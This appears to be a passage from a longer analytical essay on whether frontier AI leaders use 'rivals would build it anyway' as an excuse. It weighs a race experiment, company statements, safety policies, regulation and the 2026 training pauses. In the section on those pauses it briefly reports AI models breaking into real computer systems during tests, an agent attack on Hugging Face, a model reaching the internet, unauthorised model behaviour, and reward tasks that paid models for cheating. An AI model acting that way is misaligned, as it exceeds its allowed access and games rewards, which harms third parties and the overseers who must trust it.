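Differences between companies raise the risk further. If one developer has a 60 per cent chance of going ahead and the other four have 10 per cent each, the average is still 20 per cent, but the chance that at least one goes ahead rises to 74 per cent. A study that measured the scruples of the average AI employee could miss this, because the boldest company has the most influence on the outcome.

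These figures all hold only if the developers decide independently, but they read the same research and hire from one another. If they always reached the same decision, the chance of a release would be only 20 per cent. Shared warnings and joint safety tests could therefore reduce the danger without making any company more cautious on average.

People who fear AI may also add to the number of developers. Suppose they start a sixth company that has only a 10 per cent chance of releasing the model. The chance that at least one company releases it rises from 67 to 71 per cent. If the new company's good example lowers each rival's chance from 20 to 18 per cent, the overall chance falls back to just under 67 per cent. If its competition makes them hurry and raises each rival's chance to 22 per cent, the overall chance is 74 per cent. So whether a careful new company makes the world safer can depend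 on a small influence on its rivals, which would be very hard to measure.

### An AI race between strangers

Selection may matter less if ordinary people also take risks once they are in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this with 471 members of the public recruited on Prolific, a website for online studies. Their main analysis used 338 of them, of whom 44 per cent were South African. Each pair of players represented two companies in a race for "technological supremacy".

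In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Each player also earned points that depended on both choices:

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. The fifth round and each later one had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, which makes nine rounds on average. The player who took the most steps won 100 points, worth two pounds, and players who tied got 50 points each.

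Choosing Unsafe created a risk of a setback that would wipe out all of a player's points from the race. For someone who always chose Unsafe, the risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Choosing it in half of the rounds halved the risk. Only winners could suffer a setback, and both players in a tie counted as winners.

Over nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe tie and earn 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 points each, with no risk. Two players who always choose Unsafe also tie, but each can expect only

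(1 − maximum risk) × (50 + 9 × 2)

The table gives one player's expected points for these and two other cases.

| Choices in all nine rounds | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones, but at 60 and 90 per cent they do much worse. Even at 90 per cent, though, a player who is sure that his rival will always choose Unsafe gains by doing the same, because his payoff is 6.8 instead of 5.4. If he is sure that the rival will always choose Safe, then at 60 or 90 per cent he does better by always choosing Safe than by always choosing Unsafe. The outcome depends on what the players believe about each other,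 as it does for the three companies that would each stop if they expected the others to.

When the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent, a player facing a rival who always chose Safe could expect the most points by choosing Unsafe once in nine rounds and winning by half a step. Even in the group with the highest risk, the player's chance of a setback would be only 10 per cent, and the expected score would be about 99 points.

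Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses before collecting their data, and the data supported neither. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but the share of Unsafe choices was 56 per cent in both groups. It was 64 per cent in a group they added later, where the maximum risk was 10 per cent.

They had also expected people's attitudes to risk to affect their choices in the race. Each player had picked one of six gambles beforehand, but this choice did not predict how often they chose Unsafe. The estimate is precise enough to rule out a large effect. If people who picked the safest gamble chose Unsafe half the time, the margin of error allows for up to about 55 per cent among those who picked the riskiest. The experiment therefore gives little support to another common belief, that races are dangerous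 mainly because they attract people who love risk.

The positive findings come from analysis the researchers had not planned in advance. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In the fullest model, the coefficient was 0.607. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was in an average position in the race, this means the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 (e^0.607) times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe, which would turn a 50 per cent chance into 65 per cent. In the type of model the researchers had registered beforehand, however, the coefficient was only 0.282 and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

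The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step behind, but this was statistically significant only in a model that also accounted for the player's first-round choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that these are associations, since every choice depends on everything that has already happened in the race.

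They then built a model in which successful strategies spread through a population. With a maximum risk of 10 per cent, always choosing Unsafe did best. At 60 per cent, the best strategy was to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move, and at 90 per cent, to start with Safe and then copy. The model best reproduced the differences between the groups when it included a lot of random behaviour, so it supports this account of the players' reasoning only loosely.

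The experiment gives some reason to think that a race can lead people with no special love of risk to make unsafe choices. It has serious limits as evidence about moral erosion. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so players had no outside victim to feel guilty about harming. One player's Unsafe choice also did not replace the other's, so nobody could say that the same harm would happen anyway. A loser was safe from setbacks, whereas a company that comes second in the AI race would not escape a catastrophe caused by the winner. Finally, the players were members of the public, not people who had chosen to work on AI.

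### An experiment with AI staff

A better experiment would use employees of frontier developers as subjects, let them harm third parties, and randomly vary the chance that someone else would do the harm if they refused. None of the experiments on markets, groups or races has combined these features.

Researchers could recruit staff from several developers and people of similar age and skill from other technology companies. Each participant could take a sum of money, but doing so would cancel a donation for malaria treatment, much as in the Zurich advice experiment. If the participant refused, the money would be offered with probability r to an employee of a rival developer who had already agreed to take it. The researchers would randomly set r at 0, 0.5 or 0.9 and tell the participant its value. The sums would have to be large enough to interest well-paid engineers. Fehr and List paid executives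 ten times as much as students for the same reason.

Even an honest consequentialist would take the money more often as r rose, so that pattern alone would not show that people were using the rival as an excuse. The researchers would need a second version with no rival, in which a refusal still fails by chance, with probability r, to save the donation. Refusing has the same consequences in both versions, so if people took the money more often when a rival might otherwise take it, they would be giving the rival more weight than his effect on the donation justifies. A further set of choices, modelled on Exley's lotteries, could show how participants value uncertain donations when none of their own money is at stake.

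To test whether people in the industry overestimate how selfish their rivals are, the researchers could ask staff at one developer how many people at another would take the money, and pay them for accurate answers. They could then compare these guesses with what the rival's staff chose and with outsiders' guesses.

Separating the effect of selection from the effect of the work would take longer. The researchers would have to test job applicants before any of them started work and again a year or two later, including those who had turned the job down and those who had left. Selection would be the likely cause if new employees already differed from people who had declined an offer, and the work would be the likely cause if they changed after joining.

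Finding enough participants is a practical problem. If the effect were as large as the difference between people deciding alone about a mouse and people deciding in groups (46 against 58.6 per cent), the researchers would need about 240 people in each condition for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Fewer would be enough if everyone made decisions at several values of r, but participants might then guess the purpose and try to look consistent. Employees who volunteer may also be more scrupulous than their colleagues, and their employers may not welcome the study.

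Frontier developers have too few chief executives for a statistical test, even if every company cooperated. The experiment could show whether the people who advise these executives and carry out their decisions use the replacement excuse more than other people. To learn whether a particular leader uses it, researchers would still have to examine how that leader explains his decisions and what he does when he has the chance to stop.

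## What developers say and write into their policies

Leaders of AI companies have used the replacement argument in emails, interviews, essays and company policies for more than ten years. Their words are weak evidence of their motives, because the same sentence could come from someone looking for an excuse, someone honestly predicting what rivals will do, or a press officer trying to improve the company's image. But the statements have dates, and some commit the company to something, so we can at least check them against one another and against the laws the company supports.

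### From Google to China

On 25 May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good "for someone other than Google to do it first". The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

Altman needed the point about Google, because inevitability alone gives nobody a reason to start a company. Google would have continued whether or not he competed with it. When a rival will act either way, r and s in the earlier formula are both close to one, and a new developer adds its own harm to the rival's. The newcomer can reduce the total harm only by developing the technology first and doing it better, or by changing how the rival behaves.

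Musk left this step out when he explained in June 2025 why he had stopped "dragging my feet" on AI. He said he had not wanted to make *Terminator* real, but then realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not", and he would rather be a participant than a spectator. He thought AI would most likely be good for humanity, but added that he would like to be alive to see it even if it wasn't. Of all the leaders' statements here, this comes closest to a replacement excuse. Musk treats his own contribution as zero because others are contributing too, and then decides based on what he would enjoy. However, he was strikingly candid for someone making excuses, and he says he held back for years.

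Anthropic has relied more on the claim that its rivals would do worse. In a company statement quoted by Lawfare, it calls its work a "calculated bet", reasoning that if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused developers should be at the frontier. In January 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that if one company did not build powerful AI, others would do so "nearly as fast". In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

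The feared rival has thus changed from Google to China. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats the change as suspicious. It points out that nobody gave China as the reason when OpenAI began, and suggests that engineers now cite China because it sounds like a justification. The 2015 email fits this account. But the facts have changed too, since Amodei now puts Chinese models only six to twelve months behind. A reason found later cannot explain why somebody entered the industry, but it may still be a good reason to stay. The essay also argues that anyone who sincerely feared a race with China would at least propose a treaty. Amodei's September plan did include coordination with authoritarian governments, so this objection is weaker against him than it was in 2025.

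Anthropic's position on pausing is more exact than most of these statements. Its report *When AI Builds Itself* (4 June 2026) called for a way to slow or pause frontier training jointly across several countries, with verification, and stated that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) argues that the company's conduct does not match its words. It points out that Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public three days before the report and released two new models five days after it. But Anthropic had offered to slow down only if others did, so we would expect the releases whether or not it was sincere. Anthropic still has to explain why the smaller effect of pausing alone would not be worth having.

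### A race to the top

Amodei gives his fullest defence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He claims that Anthropic can make the other companies safer, so that the overall risk is lower than if Anthropic did not exist. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and the argument does not depend on Anthropic replacing any other company.

We can write the claim in the same terms as before. Let k be the harm that all the rivals together would do if Anthropic did not exist, k′ the harm they do given that it does, and h its own harm. Anthropic then adds

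h + k′ − k

Suppose the harm Anthropic adds (h) is 2 and the harm its rivals would cause without it (k) is 40. If Anthropic's example lowers its rivals' harm to 37, total harm falls from 40 to 39. If competition from Anthropic makes them hurry and raises their harm to 41, the total rises to 43. Anthropic reduces total harm only if it lowers its rivals' harm by more than the 2 it adds.

Amodei offers some evidence that Anthropic improves other companies' practices. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He also concedes that a company at the front does more to improve others' practices but "also accelerates the field". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues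 that Anthropic leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that recruits may praise a practice because they want to fit in. Amodei's mechanism is plausible, but he doesn't estimate how large its effect is compared with the acceleration.

Employees make similar arguments about themselves. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published his reasons for joining Anthropic, and considered whether it could be right to work for an organisation that might do more harm than good. A critic replied that he had ignored an obvious alternative, working towards an international treaty to restrain Anthropic and its rivals. This is a fair objection to many replacement arguments, which compare taking part only with standing aside. Carlsmith could answer that his work on a treaty might achieve nothing, while somebody inside a company can affect how it trains a model. He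 also made his case in public, where others could criticise it, and someone who only wanted to ease his conscience would have had little reason to do that.

Even harsh critics don't think the replacement argument explains most of what developers do. *Death Race* imagines an OpenAI researcher who reasons that the world is probably doomed with or without her, so she may as well take the salary. The essay finds "a grain of truth" in this but treats it as overdone. It puts more weight on optimism, a culture used to enormous risks, and people not quite believing their own warnings. It cites an interview in which Amodei put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent, whereas bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over fifty years. If the essay is right, a leader who gave up the replacement argument could still carry on much as before.

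### Clauses about rivals

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks require which safeguards and when the developer would delay or stop. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks each include a version of the replacement argument.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It dropped this commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, the company mainly justified the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which the danger depends on what all frontier developers do and less responsible companies could take the lead if Anthropic slowed down alone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME*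 that promises by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic now commits to matching its competitors' safety efforts. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

If every developer adopted these terms, none would have to pause in a close race, because companies only a few months apart could each say that they had no significant lead. A promise to match other companies' standards would not be a safeguard either if every company made it, because once one company lowered its standards, the rest could too.

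However, the change was smaller than it looks. Earlier versions had already warned that Anthropic might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. Outsiders also learn more from an honest conditional promise than from an absolute one that the company would drop under pressure. But an absolute promise has the advantage that breaking it embarrasses the company, which raises N, the penalty for violating a norm, while a conditional promise lets leaders go ahead without breaking their word.

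OpenAI's clause takes effect only after a rival has acted. In April 2025 OpenAI added a statement to its Preparedness Framework that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported immediate criticism of the clause. In May 2026 OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but that August it announced a rewrite of its safety rules.

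This clause is better in one way, because nobody has to guess r. The rival has already released its system, and anyone can check that. The condition about overall risk is also roughly right, since a rival's dangerous model does not make a second one harmless. The weak point is the word "meaningfully". If five companies in turn each raise the total risk by 4 per cent, each can call its own adjustment minor, but together they raise it by 22 per cent (1.04⁵ = 1.22). OpenAI would also judge for itself whether it had met the conditions.

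Both clauses permit a company to do worse when a rival goes first but don't require it, so the companies' leaders would still have to choose. In his November essay, Amodei promises, with no exception for rivals, that if Anthropic came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". This covers a much more extreme case than the policy does, since a leader can think a particular model is not yet safe and still believe that safe AI is possible. thezvi doubts that Anthropic would notice if it crossed that line.

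### Private words and public words

One test of leaders' sincerity is whether they tell each other what they tell the public. Altman's private and public statements from 2015 were fairly consistent. He told Musk, before he had a company to defend, that nobody could stop AI, and around the same time he wrote publicly that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

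But Altman's private email may also have been a sales pitch, since he was proposing a project to a rich man who was already afraid of Google. Fortune (2026) reported that in court in April 2026, Musk traced OpenAI's existence to a 2015 meeting at which Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. Altman's remark about Google may have expressed his own fear, Musk's, or both. In the version of the email in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Altman goes on to suggest that the staff could receive "startup-like compensation" while a nonprofit held the technology for the world, so personal gain was part of the plan from the beginning.

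The evidence from litigation is also skewed, because each side publishes what helps its case. The trial was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, not whether rivals could be stopped. Musk's lawyers emphasized personal notes by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, which they called a diary. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had lost a power struggle and resented it.

A company's internal forecasts of its rivals would be better evidence than its leaders' letters. A developer must estimate when competitors will release similar models to plan its own products, and it loses money if it is wrong. If the forecasts put the nearest rival a year behind while the chief executive publicly says a few months, his claim is an excuse or a slogan. If the two agree, he probably believes what he says. Outside evaluators working inside a company could make this comparison without publishing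 trade secrets, if the company showed them the forecasts. According to thezvi, developers have so far given evaluators less access than employees have, partly to protect intellectual property.

### Does the argument change with the lead?

A sincere leader should revise his estimate of r, and of how long replacement would take, as his company's position changes. Suppose a company leads by L months and pauses alone for P months, while its rivals keep their pace. It delays the frontier by the smaller of the two:

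delay = min(P, L)

If a company leads by three months, pausing for six weeks delays the frontier by six weeks, but pausing for a year delays it by only three months. "Others would build it nearly as fast" is therefore a good reason to expect little from a long pause by one company, but a poor reason to refuse a short one. A company in second place does not delay the frontier by pausing, although it still avoids whatever harm its own model would have done.

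Anthropic's public position moved in the direction this predicts. In June it stressed how little a pause by one laboratory would achieve. By September it was "currently winning that AI race" (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*), and in November it delayed a training run on its own. But its flotation, the summer's incidents and the political mood could each explain the change as well as its lead could. No leader has published a figure for r, and phrases such as "nearly as fast" and "much less" fit a lead of almost any size.

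Whether Anthropic has a significant lead is open to interpretation. Karpf's evidence was commercial: two profitable quarters in a row and success against OpenAI. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Freedom Bunker's hostile account of Amodei's November essay, reports that twelve days before the essay Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which Google says ranks first on an index of coding agents. A company that wants to avoid pausing can choose a measure on which it is behind and cite another to investors. Anthropic could prevent this by naming in advance the measure it will use and how many months count as a significant lead.

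### Rules that would stop the replacement

A leader who sincerely regrets that rivals would replace him should welcome a rule that binds all of them, but only some AI laws would make that replacement less likely.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei states that Anthropic helped to pass SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and, in early 2026, SB 315 in Illinois. He describes these as transparency laws that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical incidents. He also fought a 2025 attempt to stop states from regulating AI without a federal law to replace their rules. His support for the transparency laws is some evidence of good faith, but disclosure does not prevent a rival from building anything, and it takes fairly little extra work for a company that already publishes such material. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate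 compliance document for SB 53 alongside its own policy. OpenAI likewise published a framework for legal requirements in May 2026 that applies only parts of its internal one.

Amodei defends the modest start. In 2023 and 2024, he thought nobody knew enough about the risks to write good rules, and that early rules might miss the real dangers. By June 2026 he thought the dangers were clear enough, and he proposed that independent testers examine models above a certain computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block a release. Such a law would lower r for releases in the United States, but a rival could still train a dangerous model and use it internally.

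The proposals of 30 November would close much of that gap. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists them: risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, independent testing with power to block, evaluators inside the companies, a waiting period before a powerful model helps to build its successors, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before continuing. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report, includes in these thresholds a power to block training when a model's abilities exceed its safeguards. Amodei also argued that a single company's retreat from its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public.

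Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, while Amodei would have the law make every company wait 60 to 90 days. Someone who sincerely believes the replacement argument would do a little alone and ask for all companies to do much more together, but so would someone who expects the law to fail and wants credit for proposing it.

OpenAI has moved in the same direction, but with less detail. In June 2026 it published a blueprint for federal rules, arguing that elected governments, not any one company, should decide the pace of AI. Reuters reported that in September it pushed for mandatory national safety rules. In their November essay for OpenAI, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman complain that companies make safety decisions without knowing their rivals' standards, and they propose shared ones. Such standards would help with k, since a leader who knows how carefully his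 rivals work is less able to imagine that they are reckless. Common Dreams judges that Amodei's plan is more detailed and has more explicit limits than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

Representative Greg Casar thinks none of this is enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei's refusal to support a full stop does not by itself show that he is making an excuse, because he gives two other reasons for going on, the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely. Taking up a request by the blogger Scott Alexander, thezvi wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. If Amodei said yes, his case would depend mainly on the replacement argument. If he said no, that argument would matter much less than his essays suggest, and critics could concentrate on the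 other two reasons.

### Do the rules protect incumbents?

Many people in politics and business read the same proposals as self-interest. When Amodei published his June plan, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that he would be accused of trying to lock in Anthropic's dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. David Sacks has argued that Anthropic wants to suppress cheaper open-source models. Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of the AI video company Argil, objected in November that frontier developers can afford large legal teams and would write the rules themselves. He added that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss aligning the officials who would control it. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine and agrees with him about the race to the bottom, but doubts that a leading company should decide how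 fast everyone develops AI.

The economics behind this suspicion are sound. A safety audit that costs 20 million dollars uses 0.1 per cent of revenue at a company that earns 20 billion, and 20 per cent at one that earns 100 million. A computing threshold would exempt most small companies, but it would apply to them once they grew large enough to threaten the leaders. An equal slowdown across all companies would also keep the current leaders ahead.

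Some details of the proposals are hard to explain this way. Anthropic's own 14-day wait applies only to a model that advances the frontier. If Congress wrote the longer wait on the same terms, the leading company would have to wait while others caught up. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they obey the new rules, and wants states to be free to go further than Congress. A company trying to protect itself would more likely ask for immunity and a single weak national standard. His demands on China could reflect either caution or self-interest. Stricter export controls would give American companies more time to be careful, and measures against distillation (training a model on another's outputs) would also protect Anthropic from cheaper imitators.

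A law can serve both the public and the company that supports it, so evidence of self-interest does not show that the replacement argument is an excuse. But support for regulation is weaker evidence of sincerity when it comes from the leading company than when it comes from one the rules would hurt.

Supporting a law also costs a company little while the law is unlikely to pass. If a rule would cost the company a billion dollars and has a 2 per cent chance of passing, endorsing it costs at most 20 million on average, and much less if the endorsement hardly changes the odds. At a 40 per cent chance, the maximum is 400 million. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, and President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. But Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027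 and could push a bill through, as *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) explains. Companies will then have to respond to actual clauses. A company that needs its excuse could go on praising regulation while finding fault with every bill. A sincere company may also have honest objections to the drafting, so the amendments a company asks for will be more informative than its endorsement, especially any that would leave its own next model free to proceed.

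## What developers did when rivals could go on

OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their work several times in 2026, while no law stopped their rivals from carrying on. A pause delays a company's work and costs it money, so we can learn more about its leaders from a pause than from their support for a bill. But leaders can go ahead or hold back for very different reasons. One may use his rivals as an excuse, another may care only about profit, a third may sincerely think the risk is low, and a fourth may correctly believe that a rival would do the same harm if he stopped.

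The table shows how we expect each of them to behave when conditions change. Behaviour in bold differs from that of a leader who relies on the replacement excuse.

| What changes | Replacement excuse | Profit seeking | Sincere belief in low risk | Correct belief in replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival closes in | Fewer pauses, and even short ones get shorter | Fewer and shorter pauses | **No change** | **Long pauses get shorter, short ones stay** |
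| Rivals pause too | More and longer pauses, unless he finds another rival to cite | **Fewer pauses, to win customers while rivals wait** | **No change** | More and longer pauses |
| A rule binds all companies | Asks for exceptions beforehand, then holds back | **Does the legal minimum** | **Does the legal minimum** | **Supports the rule beforehand**, then holds back |

When a rival gets close, an honest leader and one who wants an excuse both become less willing to pause alone, but they treat short pauses differently. A company that pauses alone delays the frontier by no more than its own lead. If that lead shrinks from six months to three, an honest leader has reason to cut a four-month pause to three months but no reason to give up a six-week pause, while a leader who wants an excuse gives up both.

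These are only tendencies. A profit seeker will pause, whatever his rivals do, if lawsuits over an accident could cost him more than a delay would. A leader who thought the risk was low will pause when something shows him he was wrong. Most leaders probably have several of these motives.

### The pauses of 2026

The main sources for the summer are OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its later post *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). For the end of September, there are two news reports. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a statement by OpenAI, and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* gives the date on which OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Much of the paused work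 was reinforcement learning, a stage after pre-training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

| Company and dates | What stopped | Trigger | Length | What continued | What rivals were doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to August | Reinforcement learning for the latest models meant for release; the largest planned run | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that the Astra model might be a critical cyber risk | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Anthropic halted some training too, but had not yet announced it |
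| Anthropic, around August | Cyber tests of unreleased models; riskier reinforcement learning | Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests | Several weeks for the training; some of it was still waiting on 31 August | Lower-risk training | OpenAI was holding back Astra, which it released on 3 September |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error | 11 days | Tests in which AI agents tried to break out of OpenAI's systems | Amodei had called for slower development on 12 September |
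| OpenAI, 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers | Not stated | Training of frontier models, from 1 October | Google brought out its Gemini 4 models that autumn |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pre-training of the next model; general release of new frontier models; full internal use of one model | None, according to Amodei | At least six weeks for pre-training | Smaller-scale research | Google launched Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November |

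OpenAI's summer pause took up time and computing power. Right after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, and it checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It now monitors much more of its training, and it estimates that the monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. On 7 August it also slowed the release of Astra, although that model had played no part in the attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously slowed one of its own models because of its cyber capabilities.

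Anthropic's halts overlapped with OpenAI's, but neither company had promised the other anything. OpenAI announced its pause on 18 August and Anthropic on 31 August. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, Altman wrote that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", which implies that he thought restraint could be useful even if not everyone joined in.

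Yet we can learn little about the replacement excuse from these pauses, because it hardly applies to the harm that caused them. If OpenAI restrains its own agents, no rival's agents will attack Hugging Face in their place. In the earlier formula, r is close to zero for such harm, so even a leader who relies heavily on the excuse cannot use it here. We would expect a company to pause after such an accident whichever of the four motives its leader had.

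The same is true of the September pause, though OpenAI seems to have used the time well. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that teams of AI agents tested the company's defences and found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses in its own systems and blocked internet access before it resumed training.

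OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is more informative, because a release would have earned money and a rival could sell a similar model instead. KTVU reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns and that the company wanted to balance the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. However, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only 25 days earlier, so postponing an upgrade was less risky for its business than it would have been with nothing new to sell.

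The record also includes only what companies chose to disclose. In April, before any of the July incidents, Anthropic froze all changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of them, including some that rewarded models for cheating. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new product features. Outsiders learned of this only from the post of 31 August, when Anthropic had reason to show that it had been careful. OpenAI had also disclosed, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), that it had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after seeing failures that its tests had missed. We know much less about cases in which leaders rejected a proposed pause.

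### Anthropic's November delay

The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November is a better test. He wrote that no incident had caused it, nor had any credible concern that one had occurred. Mathur explains in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had raised the safety and security standards it requires before training its next generation of models. It wanted time to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine how a model works) from theft. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to such projects, mainly from teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders.

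Twelve days earlier Google had launched Gemini 4 Neon, which by Google's account ranked first on an index of coding agents, ahead of Anthropic's best model. Amodei could have used the replacement excuse and told staff and shareholders that Google was now ahead and that waiting would achieve nothing. Anthropic had already made this argument in its February policy, which said that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The policy also allowed Anthropic to continue when it had no significant lead. Anthropic delayed the training anyway, and promised a longer delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

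This counts against a simple excuse account, in which a company always hurries when a rival gets close. If Google was ahead, it also fits badly with a correct belief in replacement, because a company in second place cannot delay the frontier by waiting. The decision makes more sense if Amodei was thinking about harm that no rival would do in Anthropic's place, such as a break-in by Anthropic's own model. He may also have believed that Anthropic was still ahead overall, since an index of coding agents measures only part of what a model can do, and a company knows more about its unreleased models than outsiders do.

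But the six-week delay is a weak test of Amodei's motives. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that he called the time "very substantial in a race" this close. Yet he risked rather little if American rivals are a few months apart, as he estimates. A company with a three-month lead would still have half of it after six weeks, even if its rivals never slowed down. A leader who mainly wanted to look responsible could accept that loss, but would lose the lead altogether by delaying a year.

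The true loss may be even smaller. Amodei acknowledges in his notes that smaller-scale research continued and would make up for some of the delay, though by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). But METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that pace, a six-week wait loses about as much progress as a twelve-week wait would have in 2025.

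A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how strongly the delay suggests that the leader was sincere. Suppose a sincere leader had a 60 per cent chance of ordering the delay in these circumstances, and a leader using an excuse had a 30 per cent chance. An observer who had thought both kinds of leader equally likely should now be 67 per cent confident that the leader is sincere. If the delay had lasted a year, the chances might have been 10 and 1 per cent, and the observer would then be 91 per cent confident.

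Two more facts make the test harder to interpret. First, we do not know when Anthropic's leaders decided to wait. If they decided before 18 November, they were not defying Neon at the time, although they kept to the decision after Google's launch. Second, while Google was catching up, other rivals seemed readier to slow down. OpenAI had paused twice, and both Altman and Musk had endorsed Amodei's September call. A leader who relies on the excuse should pause less when Google catches up but more when OpenAI pauses, so the theory of motives is consistent with either pausing or continuing.

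We should learn more in January. If Google has moved further ahead by then and the safety work is unfinished, a longer delay would be much stronger evidence of sincerity than the first six weeks. If Anthropic started on time, it would be hard to learn anything, because its leaders could say they had met their standards. They could make that claim easier to judge by publishing in advance the results they require.

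### Shareholders, safety problems and a possible law

Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November could have influenced the decision in either direction. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) describes investors who want AI companies to release models as quickly as possible, and reports that Anthropic's shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 in the week before the announcement. A chief executive in that position has good reason to avoid bad news about his next product. Amodei wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

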